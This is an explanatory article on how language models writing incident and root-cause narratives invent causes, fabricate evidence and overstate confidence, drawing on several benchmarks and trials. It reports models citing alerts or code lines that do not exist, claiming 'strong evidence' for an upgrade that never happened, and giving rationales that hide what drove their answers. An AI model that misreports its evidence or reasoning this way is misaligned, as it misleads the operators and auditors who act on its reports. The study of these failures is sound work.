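# Invented causes and overconfidence in AI-written incident narratives, and the use of quoted evidence to limit them

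## What is an incident narrative, and how can it go wrong?

An incident narrative is a prose account of what happened, why it happened and what people did about it. An incident is an unplanned event that people must diagnose and resolve, such as a cloud service outage, an intrusion into a company's network, failed jobs on a supercomputer or an aircraft landing on the wrong runway. Since about 2023, researchers and software companies have used large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write part of these narratives. An LLM can produce a fluent account that names a cause no record shows or presents a guess as a finding.

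The main appeal of using AI to write incident narratives is saving time. Google (2024) estimated that a person needs nearly an hour to write a thorough summary of a security incident, and reported that its staff wrote summaries 51% faster with a model's help. The evidence from a later experiment at Google was weaker. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) found that security analysts took an average of 250 seconds when they edited a draft by Gemini 1.5 Flash and 310 seconds when they started from nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant in their sample.

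The operator is the person who acts on the narrative. An on-call engineer reads it to decide which change to undo, and a security analyst to decide which machine to cut off. Computing centre staff and aviation safety investigators also use such accounts, usually with more time to think. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that writes briefs for on-call engineers, puts the root cause near the top, so engineers read it before the detailed evidence. Microsoft's Security Copilot drafts a summary when an analyst opens an incident. In its training material for the product, Microsoft lists the steps that may follow: isolating devices, resetting credentials, revoking sessions and blocking files. It also tells analysts to validate important findings before drastic steps such as isolating a production server.

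That human check can be minimal. In a demonstration Microsoft published in 2026, a model diagnosed and repaired a database outage while people did little more than click to approve. The repair opened the database to public network access and added a firewall rule. If the diagnosis had been wrong, approving the repair would have exposed the database without fixing the outage.

Kramer and colleagues say that affected stakeholders, auditors, legal experts and analysts who study past cases also read these narratives later, and warn that an inaccurate summary carries business and legal risk. One analyst in their study corrected a draft in which the model had written that a ticket was closed because no action was needed. The closing note gave a different reason, a lack of supporting data, which would lead an auditor to quite different conclusions.

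### From telemetry to a cause

Engineers who diagnose a computer failure usually start from telemetry, the records a system makes about itself. Telemetry includes logs, which are time-stamped messages from programs; metrics, which are numbers sampled over time, such as processor load; and traces, which follow a single request from one service to the next. Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started an incident, as distinct from its symptoms.

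The distinction between symptoms and causes matters because the two can appear far apart, as in the cloud systems described in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026). A checkout page might time out because a database is slow, and the database might be slow because a disk on a shared machine is full. An account that stops at the checkout page describes only a symptom. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, root cause analysis usually produces a ranked list of suspected causes with log snippets, affected components and, where possible, a chain that links symptoms to causes.

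A model can take part in this work as a summariser or as an agent. A summariser writes its account from text that someone else has selected, such as a ticket, a list of alerts or an incident report. It can only leave out or guess whatever that text lacks. An agent can run queries and commands through surrounding software. In one common design, which Riddell and colleagues tested, the model writes a step of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the process until it settles on a cause. In March 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released an agent that starts investigating when an alert arrives and consults telemetry, code and deployment data by itself.

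Microsoft gives a short worked example in its documentation for a similar product, Azure SRE Agent. A web shop's orders page returns errors. The agent rules out a recent deployment as the cause because the last one was three days ago and the errors began within the past half hour. It then finds the database at 98% of its capacity, with queries taking four times as long as normal. It concludes that the root cause is a table without an index, a structure that lets a database find rows without reading all of them. Measurements support each step, but although the missing index explains why the query is slow, it does not explain why the trouble began half an hour ago.

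An agent can thus reach evidence outside a summariser's input, but it can also misreport what it found. The failures that Riddell and colleagues catalogue include fabricated evidence, where a model cites an alert or log entry that is not in its material, and spurious causal attribution, where it causally links events without evidence.

### The Admin Console incident

On 18 July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. Google Cloud (2022) later explained that engineers had changed the configuration of the Global Service Load Balancer, which directs incoming requests to servers. The change moved servers to new addresses, but the server that handled attachments was not ready for the move, so the upload service became unreachable. Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they investigated, and ended the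 incident by rolling back the change.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) used this incident in a test of eight models. They gave each model a title and a short summary, with anything that revealed the cause or the repair removed, and asked it to predict both. The summary of this incident covers the date and duration, the failed uploads, the share of users affected (all of them, in both the Cloud Console and the Admin Console) and the fact that customers could still create support cases. It contains nothing about servers, configuration changes or repairs.

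One model answered with a sentence on the cause and a sentence on the repair. The published example doesn't name the model, but it was one of eight, ranging from GPT-5.2 to open models with 8 billion parameters. The table lists each claim in the two sentences and whether the summary supports it. A cause or action is invented if the available evidence does not show it, even if it later proves true.

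| Claim in the model's text | Mark | Hedge | What Google Cloud recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root cause was "a failure in the file upload functionality" of the Admin Console | Supported observation, offered as a cause | None | Uploads failed, in the Cloud Console as well |
| An issue with "the backend service, API, or database" lay behind it | Invented cause | "likely" | A load-balancer configuration change |
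| Users could not attach files to support cases | Supported observation | None | The same |
| Engineers identified the root cause | Invented action | None | They did |
| They implemented a fix to restore uploads | Invented action | None | They disabled attachments, then rolled back the change |
| They sent updates to users | Invented action | None | Nine status entries that day |
| They conducted a post-mortem analysis | Invented action | None | A final report on 11 August |

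The sentence on the cause follows a pattern that Tran and colleagues found to be common, "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B the fault behind it. Here A comes from the summary and is right, while B is a guess, marked as one only by the word "likely". The guess has some basis, since the load-balancer change did cut the backend off from the upload service. But it places the fault where the failure surfaced. An engineer who believed it could have spent hours searching the service's code, its API (the interface through which other programs call it) and its database, when the fix was to undo a recent network change.

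The sentence on the repair has no hedge. Its claims are hard to call false, because engineers do these things after almost any outage. They are also nearly useless, because they omit the rollback, the one step an operator could copy next time. The model also listed the post-mortem as part of the resolution, although Google Cloud published its final report 24 days after uploads worked again.

Tran and colleagues asked the model to predict the cause after removing the evidence for it from the summary. The only supported answer was that the summary did not show the cause, but they scored such abstentions as incorrect predictions.

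Models can make these errors even when they aren't missing information. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash received the full investigation record of each incident and only had to condense it. It still stated a guess about how a key had leaked, and in another summary it incorrectly wrote that the team was working with a manufacturer.

### Four ways for a claim to be good or bad

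The word "accurate" is not precise enough to describe what went wrong in the Admin Console text. A claim is true if it matches what happened, and grounded if the evidence supplied supports it. The model may also give a rationale, the reasons for its conclusion, which is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to the answer. A claim carries fitting confidence if its wording is as strong as the evidence warrants and no stronger. Any one of these four properties can fail while the other three hold.

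A model can use its evidence correctly and still make a false claim if the evidence is wrong. Kramer and colleagues note that analysts record hypotheses as they work, so a ticket can contain outdated statements. Suppose the only relevant entry in a ticket lists a weak password as the cause of a break-in, but the attacker used a stolen key. A model that writes "the attacker probably used a weak password" and cites that entry has made a false claim without mishandling its evidence.

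The claim about updates to users in the Admin Console text would fail on grounding alone if it were hedged to read, "Google probably posted updates, as cloud providers usually do." This version is true, suitably cautious and open about relying on general knowledge, but nothing in the summary supports it. Readers who treat a narrative as a record of the incident need to know this, because filling in what usually happens will eventually produce a step that nobody took.

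Google Cloud's reports on one incident show how a narrative can be correct but overconfident. On 3 August 2022, Google Cloud attributed the failure to the load balancer "from preliminary analysis" and warned that the information could change. A model that had only this notice and wrote "the root cause was a load-balancer change" would have been right and could have cited the notice as evidence, but it would have left out the warning that the finding was preliminary. The same sentence would have been fine eight days later, after the final report.

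A single wrong answer does not prove that a model is overconfident, though. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so it has to be measured over many answers. If the causes a model labels "likely" are right seven times in ten, the Admin Console guess may be one of the three that are wrong.

Unfaithfulness is the hardest failure to see, because it can leave the text unchanged. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then looked for a matching document, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The wording and the citation are the same in both cases.

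The same problem can arise with incident reports. Google Cloud's are on the public web, and Tran and colleagues could not rule out that such reports were in the training data of some of their models. A model given the full Admin Console report might therefore name the load balancer from memory and still cite the report. This would not harm the reader on that incident, but a reader who learned to trust the citations this way would also trust them on a new incident, where the model would have to find the cause in the report instead of recalling it.

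Papers use "faithful" for two of the four properties, which makes the distinction harder to follow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both senses. In traditional research on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it, while in research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on security incident reports, uses the word for support by evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, uses it for the model's reasoning and distinguishes it from plausibility, because an explanation can persuade people and still not reflect the computations that produced the answer.

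Wallat and colleagues criticize this inconsistency, and they call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. A buyer who reads that a reporting tool is "faithful" should therefore ask which property its makers tested. It is clearer to call a claim "grounded" when the evidence supports it, and to keep "faithful" for a rationale that reflects how the model reached its answer.

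Three remedies try to tie a narrative to something that a person or a program can check. The simplest requires the model to attach an evidence span, an exact stretch of source text such as a log line, to each claim. Software can then confirm that the text exists in the source, and a reader can judge whether it supports the claim. The second, structured extraction, replaces free prose with fixed, typed fields, such as the affected service, the start time and the cause, and can include a value for "unknown". The third suits agents and uses software to check claims against the tool record, which is the stored input and output of each query that the model ran. *GSAR* (2026) takes this approach and defines a claim as a statement, an evidence type and references to material such as raw tool outputs.

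## How often do models invent causes or evidence?

How much the three remedies can help depends on how often models go wrong without them. In a 2026 study, Tran and colleagues read 375 root causes predicted by three models and labelled 22% of them hallucinations. Riddell and colleagues, also in 2026, had a model read the reasoning behind 3,073 diagnoses by open models, and it flagged fabricated evidence in roughly half of them. Newer models have since surpassed the ones in both studies. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), Huang, Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave the right cause as its first answer in 51% of test incidents, but they did not count invented causes or evidence.

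### Causes predicted from incident reports

Tran and colleagues' CloudIR-Bench contains 950 public incident reports: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. Companies write these reports after an incident, so two annotators with software engineering experience first cut the sentences that revealed the cause or the repair. GPT-4.1 then condensed the rest into the summaries that the models received.

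The researchers drew 25 incidents at random from each of the five sources and checked the answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 for correctness. This gave them 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted repairs to check. The paper's text gives the total as 700, but its tables add up to 750, and its percentages match the tables.

| Annotators' label | Causes | Repairs |
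|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 | 8 |
| Correct, but missing details | 90 | 82 |
| Correct, but with factual errors | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong: hallucination (factual errors) | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong: reasoning error | 73 | 29 |
| Wrong: no prediction, for lack of evidence | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong: other | 103 | 66 |
| Total | 375 | 375 |

The models identified the correct cause in 99 of 375 answers (26.4%), and only seven of those matched the official explanation precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 were hallucinations. There may have been more, because the largest group of errors is "other", which the paper describes as unknown error.

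Repairs were correct 25.9% of the time, about as often as causes, but 177 of the 278 wrong answers were hallucinations. This is unsurprising, since a description of symptoms contains even less information about what engineers later did than about what broke.

GPT-4.1 got 49 of 125 repair predictions right, compared with 28 for Qwen and 20 for the DeepSeek model. The three models did about equally well on causes, with 32 to 34 right each, but GPT-4.1 had the most hallucinations, with 36.

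"Invented cause" is a broader term than "hallucination" because it also covers lucky guesses. If the annotators removed everything that revealed the cause, the models invented most of the causes they named, including many of the 99 correct ones. Only 16 of the 375 answers (about 4%) named no cause. These abstentions count as wrong, and excluding them raises the share of correct answers only from 26.4% to 27.6%.

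Some clues to the cause probably remained after the cutting. Tran and colleagues report the two annotators' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For the summaries, causes and repairs, kappa was about 0.9 on the Azure and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 on those from GitHub and Atlassian, which supplied 40% of the hand-checked incidents. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, but they had not worked on the incidents and could not always know which detail revealed the cause.

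### Why word overlap rewards wrong causes

Reading answers by hand is slow, so most of the scores in CloudIR-Bench come from software that compares a model's answer with the official explanation. BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words, so it can give credit for synonyms.

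In April 2022, in one incident from the collection, Gmail delivered email late around the world. The official explanation of the cause uses 20 words for a configuration change that affected how Gmail managed traffic and another 33 for the delayed and rejected email. The report's section on customer impact, which was part of the material GPT-4.1 summarized, describes the same symptoms in nearly the same words. An answer that wrongly blamed a failed disk and then repeated the symptoms could therefore match about 60% of the official text word for word, while the correct answer "somebody misconfigured the routing" would match almost none of it.

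Tran and colleagues found this pattern in real answers, including the one about the Admin Console. Common words such as "users" and stock phrases such as "the incident was resolved by" raised the scores further.

The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model is right. For predicted causes, every model's top-ranked answers averaged a BERTScore between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every set of reports, and no BLEU-4 score was much above 3. GPT-4.1 had the highest BERTScore on three of the five sets, but it also had the most hallucinated causes in the hand-checked sample. When the researchers added similar past incidents to its prompt, its BERTScore on GitHub's reports rose by about a point, while its BLEU-4 score fell to zero.

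This weakness affects much of the early research. In 2023, Ahmed and colleagues adapted versions of GPT-3 to private incident reports at Microsoft and scored the predicted causes by their similarity to the recorded ones. Roy and colleagues also used text similarity when they tested agents in 2024, but they counted reasoning errors as well. Tran and colleagues adapted their labels from that study. OpenRCA, a 2025 test, avoids the problem by asking for specific items that software can mark as right or wrong, such as the faulty component and the time the fault began.

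### Fabricated evidence in diagnoses

An exact answer key shows whether a diagnosis is right, but not whether the model had any grounds for it. Riddell and colleagues therefore examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering.

The study used 300 faults from two test systems, MicroSS and an online shop (Online Boutique). For each fault, software turned the raw telemetry into a list of alerts, such as one for a metric that moved more than three standard deviations from its average. The models received this list and a map of the system showing which service calls which and which machine each one runs on. They had to return three suspected causes in order of likelihood, each with a component, a type of fault, the path by which the trouble spread and a justification. The alerts and the map were the only evidence about the incident, so any other alert cited in a justification did not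 exist.

The six models were all open and could run on a company's own machines. They ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion. Each model was run in up to three ways. In the single-pass method, the model received everything at once and answered. In ReAct, the usual agent loop, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that looked up alerts or connections. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, carried it out step by step and revised it along the way. The experiment consisted of 48,000 runs and took 228 days of computing time.

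Accuracy was low. The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, listed the right component and fault type among its three suspects for 36% of the MicroSS faults and 9% of the Online Boutique faults. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%.

The researchers then read 170 outputs to build a list of 16 reasoning failures, and had GPT-5 apply the list to 3,073 reasoning traces, about 100 for each combination of model, method and test system. Riddell's thesis, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), gives the share of traces with each failure.

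| Failure | Meaning | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential insufficiency | Evidence too weak or general for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Spurious causal attribution | A causal link that neither alerts nor map support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Fabricated evidence | An alert, metric, log or trace that does not exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Unjustified specificity | Blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
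| Metric misreading | For example, taking a fall for a rise | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picking alerts without a sensible order of priority | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Temporal misordering | A cause that comes after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Internal contradiction | Statements that cannot all be true | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Confused provenance | Blaming the component that reported the symptom | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
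| Invalid inference | A logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Arithmetic error | A wrong sum or count | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Anchoring | Settling early on one suspect | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Excessive speculation | Long or circular guessing | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Failure to update | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repetition | Going over the same ground without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
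| Role confusion | Treating an imagined tool result as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

The average trace had 4.6 failures in a single pass, 4.8 with Plan-and-Execute and 5.1 with ReAct. Tools reduced fabrication only a little and introduced failures that rarely occur in a single pass, such as repetition. The lower figures for Plan-and-Execute may also be too low, because a run that breaks off may have fewer finished claims in which GPT-5 could find a fault. With that method, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters failed to complete 87% of its runs, and Llama 3.2 77%.

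Models also don't always use the tools they are given. With ReAct, the smaller Qwen model explored the system map in only 23% of its runs, while the other models did so in about 95%. The smaller Qwen model still had to describe how each fault had spread, and on MicroSS only 2% of its runs produced at least one path that existed on the map.

The fabrication figures apply to whole traces, each with three suspected causes. GPT-5 marked a trace if any of the three rested on fabricated evidence, so the share of individual claims with made-up support must be lower than the table's figures, perhaps much lower. The labels were also checked only lightly. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the 3,073 labelled traces and reported a kappa of 0.92, which is very high. But the team had already spent seven rounds adjusting the definitions and GPT-5's instructions until human and model readings matched,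 so some agreement was expected.

### Which failures go with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues also examined which failures predict a wrong diagnosis by comparing the share of correct diagnoses in traces with and without each failure. For example, if 30% of diagnoses are right without a certain failure and 15% are right with it, the difference is 15 percentage points, and the failure is associated with half the chance of a correct diagnosis.

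The four failures that stood out were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 points and at least a 45% lower chance of a correct answer. All four are faults in how a model searches. For instance, a model that anchors on the checkout service may cite only real alerts about that service and never look at the database, so checking that every cited alert exists would not catch the fault.

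These associations may not be causal. A hard incident can make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly, without the repetition causing the error. The associations can also be misleading. Excessive speculation was associated with more correct answers in ReAct but far fewer in Plan-and-Execute, probably because 81% of the speculative traces in Plan-and-Execute also ran into execution errors, such as hitting the step limit, compared with 0.5% in ReAct.

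The requirement to give three suspects also made two failures, evidential insufficiency and confused provenance, appear to increase the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model correctly names a full disk as its first suspect, on good evidence, but has no idea what else might be wrong. It must still name two more suspects, so it adds weakly supported guesses. The trace then counts as correct because one of the three suspects is right, and also as having insufficient evidence because the other two lack support. Riddell and colleagues saw models reach for extra suspects in this way. The same rule probably inflates the count of fabricated evidence, since a model with one good idea has to justify two others.

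### An imaginary product ID

A smaller trial shows how a model can invent a cause during an investigation. ClickHouse, whose database stores telemetry, wanted to know whether models could do the diagnostic work of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep online services running. In *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) ran a demonstration web shop with simulated customers and switched on one built-in fault at a time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro access to the telemetry, told them users had reported problems, and asked for the root cause. If a model failed, they gave it hints.

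In one test, payments failed for customers with "gold" loyalty status. Claude and o3 identified this fault on the first attempt. Gemini first gave the cause as slow responses from a connection that is meant to stay open, and identified the real fault only after a hint about payments.

A harder fault made a cache, a store of recently used data, grow until the shop's product recommendation service became overloaded. No model identified the cache at the first attempt. Gemini attributed the fault to the long-lived connection again, then to the shop's front end, then to network delays. After further hints, it identified that the service was using all of its processor capacity. When Palacin and Brown asked why, it gave a "poisoned" product ID as the cause, without evidence, and then searched the data for proof. It reported finding none and went back to DNS, the system that translates names into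 network addresses, as the cause. The data contained DNS errors, but they were unrelated to the fault.

Gemini could at least test its guess about a poisoned product, because it had the telemetry. A model that summarises a ticket has no telemetry to search, so the same guess could have reached the operator unchecked.

The other models invented things too. OpenAI's o3 eventually linked the problem to the cache, but its explanation cited lines of code that do not exist in the application, whose source code it had never seen. GPT-4.1 needed so much help that Palacin and Brown finally told it that engineers had recently upgraded the relevant function. It then reported "strong evidence" that the upgrade had slowed the service and recommended reversing or adjusting it. Palacin and Brown had introduced the fault with a switch in the demonstration software, and they mention no upgrade in their description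 of the setup.

The trial included only four faults, which is too few to estimate a rate. It also used one simple prompt, and its faults were easier to detect than real ones, according to InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management*. Palacin and Brown also tested GPT-5, which came out during the study, and it performed about as well as o3. InfoQ also reports that every model wrote a strong first draft of a root cause report. An operator therefore cannot tell from the quality of the writing whether the investigation succeeded.

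People misdiagnose incidents too. InfoQ describes a study by Tomasz Szandała in which engineers were right 62% of the time on eight staged failures, compared with 44% to 58% for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral-small. Better prompts raised the models' accuracy to between 60% and 74%, while the engineers' accuracy rose to over 80%.

### Results from newer models

The August 2026 tests by Huang and colleagues give the best indication of how far these findings still apply. They ran four models on 335 incidents in OpenRCA, from a telecom company, a bank and an online market, and 270 in RCAEval, where researchers had deliberately introduced faults into open-source applications. Each model worked inside a general-purpose coding agent, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and had to find the cause in raw telemetry. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the right component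 and, where applicable, the right type of fault and the time it began.

| Model | First answer correct | With lessons from earlier incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3% | 48.4% |

This is a clear advance on the open models that Riddell and colleagues tested. Their Online Boutique faults came from OpenRCA's market system, where their best model ranked the right component and fault type first in 3.5% of cases. GPT-5.5 got 23.2% of the market cases right without ready-made alerts or a map. The comparison is rough because the two tests score answers differently, and GPT-5.5's first answer was still wrong in more than three-quarters of the market cases. The scores for single systems are also imprecise, because Huang and colleagues tested on only the last fifth of each set, about 120 incidents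 in all. They left out the most expensive models, such as Claude Opus, and stronger models have appeared since.

An agent in these tests can give a wrong answer without fabricating anything. In one telecom incident, an agent blamed a sudden slowdown on network errors at one machine because the error count had jumped the most. The jump was real, but that count always fluctuated under heavy load. The actual cause was an overloaded processor in a different component, and the processor's reading had risen only modestly from nearly zero. The agent could have correctly quoted every number it relied on from the telemetry and still named the wrong cause.

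Huang and colleagues describe an experienced engineer at a large cloud provider who made much the same mistake. The engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a coworker reported that fixing it had not helped, and the cause was later found to be an overloaded processor elsewhere. The engineer wrote down what had been misleading and solved a similar incident six days later by checking the processors first.

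The right-hand column of the table shows the results when a model gets such notes. Software used the confirmed causes of earlier incidents on the same system to compare the model's successful and failed diagnoses, then turned the differences into rules for later incidents. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from about 40% to about 90% during this training, but it was only 66% on the incidents held back for the test.

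Familiarity with a system may also help explain the much higher figures that companies report from their own operations. Brown reports in *AI SRE agents*, a ClickHouse page last updated in July 2026, that agents at the website builder Wix identify root causes with 90% accuracy and add diagnostic information to more than 30,000 alerts a month. These agents work with the same company's systems every day, whereas a model in a benchmark is usually tested on a system that is new to it. People at Wix still make every decision about repairs.

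## Why do models name a cause that the evidence does not show?

Models can invent causes for several reasons. The request may ask for a cause that the input does not contain. Training may have rewarded guessing more than declining to answer. Or a model may reach its answer one way and then write reasons that describe another. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they suggest different fixes, and researchers have tested them mostly outside incident work.

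### A request for a cause that the input lacks

In CloudIR-Bench, models rarely declined to name a cause, even though the researchers had cut it from the summaries. Models sometimes guess even when they are allowed to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

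In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how much the request itself contributes to invention, using citations instead of causes. Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

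Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points. It also raised fabrication more than asking for a longer answer did, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the analysis Naboulsi preregistered. Asking for a root cause may have the same effect, because it also creates a gap for the answer to fill, but the experiment did not test causes.

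When the evidence does not show a cause, models probably name one that is common in their training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2023 finding about models that had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise. The models sometimes relied on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data instead of on the premise. A model trained on many public outage reports could likewise name a configuration change or an overloaded database because those causes are common in such reports.

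Missing information cannot explain every case, though, since the model that Kramer and colleagues tested made guesses even with the full investigation record.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. To show why this leads to errors, they compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half are valid and half are random errors. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that help it sort valid spellings from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth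 of birthdays wrong. The cause of a particular outage is more like a birthday than a spelling rule, although telemetry can provide information about it that was missing from the training text.

Post-training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests give no credit for declining. Suppose a model's best guess is that a full disk caused an outage, and the guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero, the guess averages 0.3 points. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

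If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining always scores zero, so guessing scores more on average only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the average score for a guess.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty | 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
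| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In CloudIR-Bench, Tran and colleagues counted 99 correct causes and 260 wrong ones, excluding abstentions. Even with a one-point penalty, the three models would have scored −161 in total, less than if they had declined every question.

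Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and methods, so the scores can discourage methods that make a model abstain when it is unsure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the scoring deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

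Stating the penalty in the question also helped, but not enough. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the one-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the stated penalty was three or nine points.

Developers can also use a right-or-wrong rule as the reward in training, and several experiments show that this can reduce abstention. In *TruthRL* (2025), such a reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that scored abstention above a wrong answer but below a right one preserved it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard training of this kind could cut a model's refusals to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Refusals largely recovered when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training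 data.

Training can also make models admit uncertainty more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gave an admission of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterward it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

### Objections to the guessing argument

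Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that incentives change only a model's surface behavior. A transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, must produce another word, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text, not knowledge of the world. They conclude that transformers will inevitably invent claims unless an outside system checks each claim against a trusted source and blocks those that fail.

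This understates what training can do. "I don't know" is also a string of words, and the experiments above show that models can learn to produce it without losing most of their correct answers. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others would never invent anything. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that training a model to abstain doesn't guarantee anything about its next answer.

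It is also hard to teach models when to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of different rewards for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. As the reward rose, Granite-3.3-2B went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Qwen-3-4B did better, abstaining on 41% of the questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely abstained at first, which left few abstentions to reward during training. This is discouraging for incident work, where nobody supplies a list of possible causes.

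Training can also get stuck with a model that always abstains. One common method has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the rest. If the model abstains every time, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing more. *KARL* (2026) reports this failure with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives similar failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose.

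It is also unclear how far the guessing argument extends from wrong answers to made-up evidence. Naboulsi found that post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, which fits the argument. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The rise could also have occurred because the models were simply following the request. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training. The abstention experiments did change the reward, so the guessing argument is better supported as an explanation of why models answer instead of abstaining than of why they fabricate evidence.

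### Reasons written to fit an answer

A model's rationale may also leave out what led it to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as worked examples in which the answer was always (A), or a user's remark that suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

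Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites work by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach the correct answer after the researchers cut the models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it. In those cases, the answer cannot have depended on every written step.

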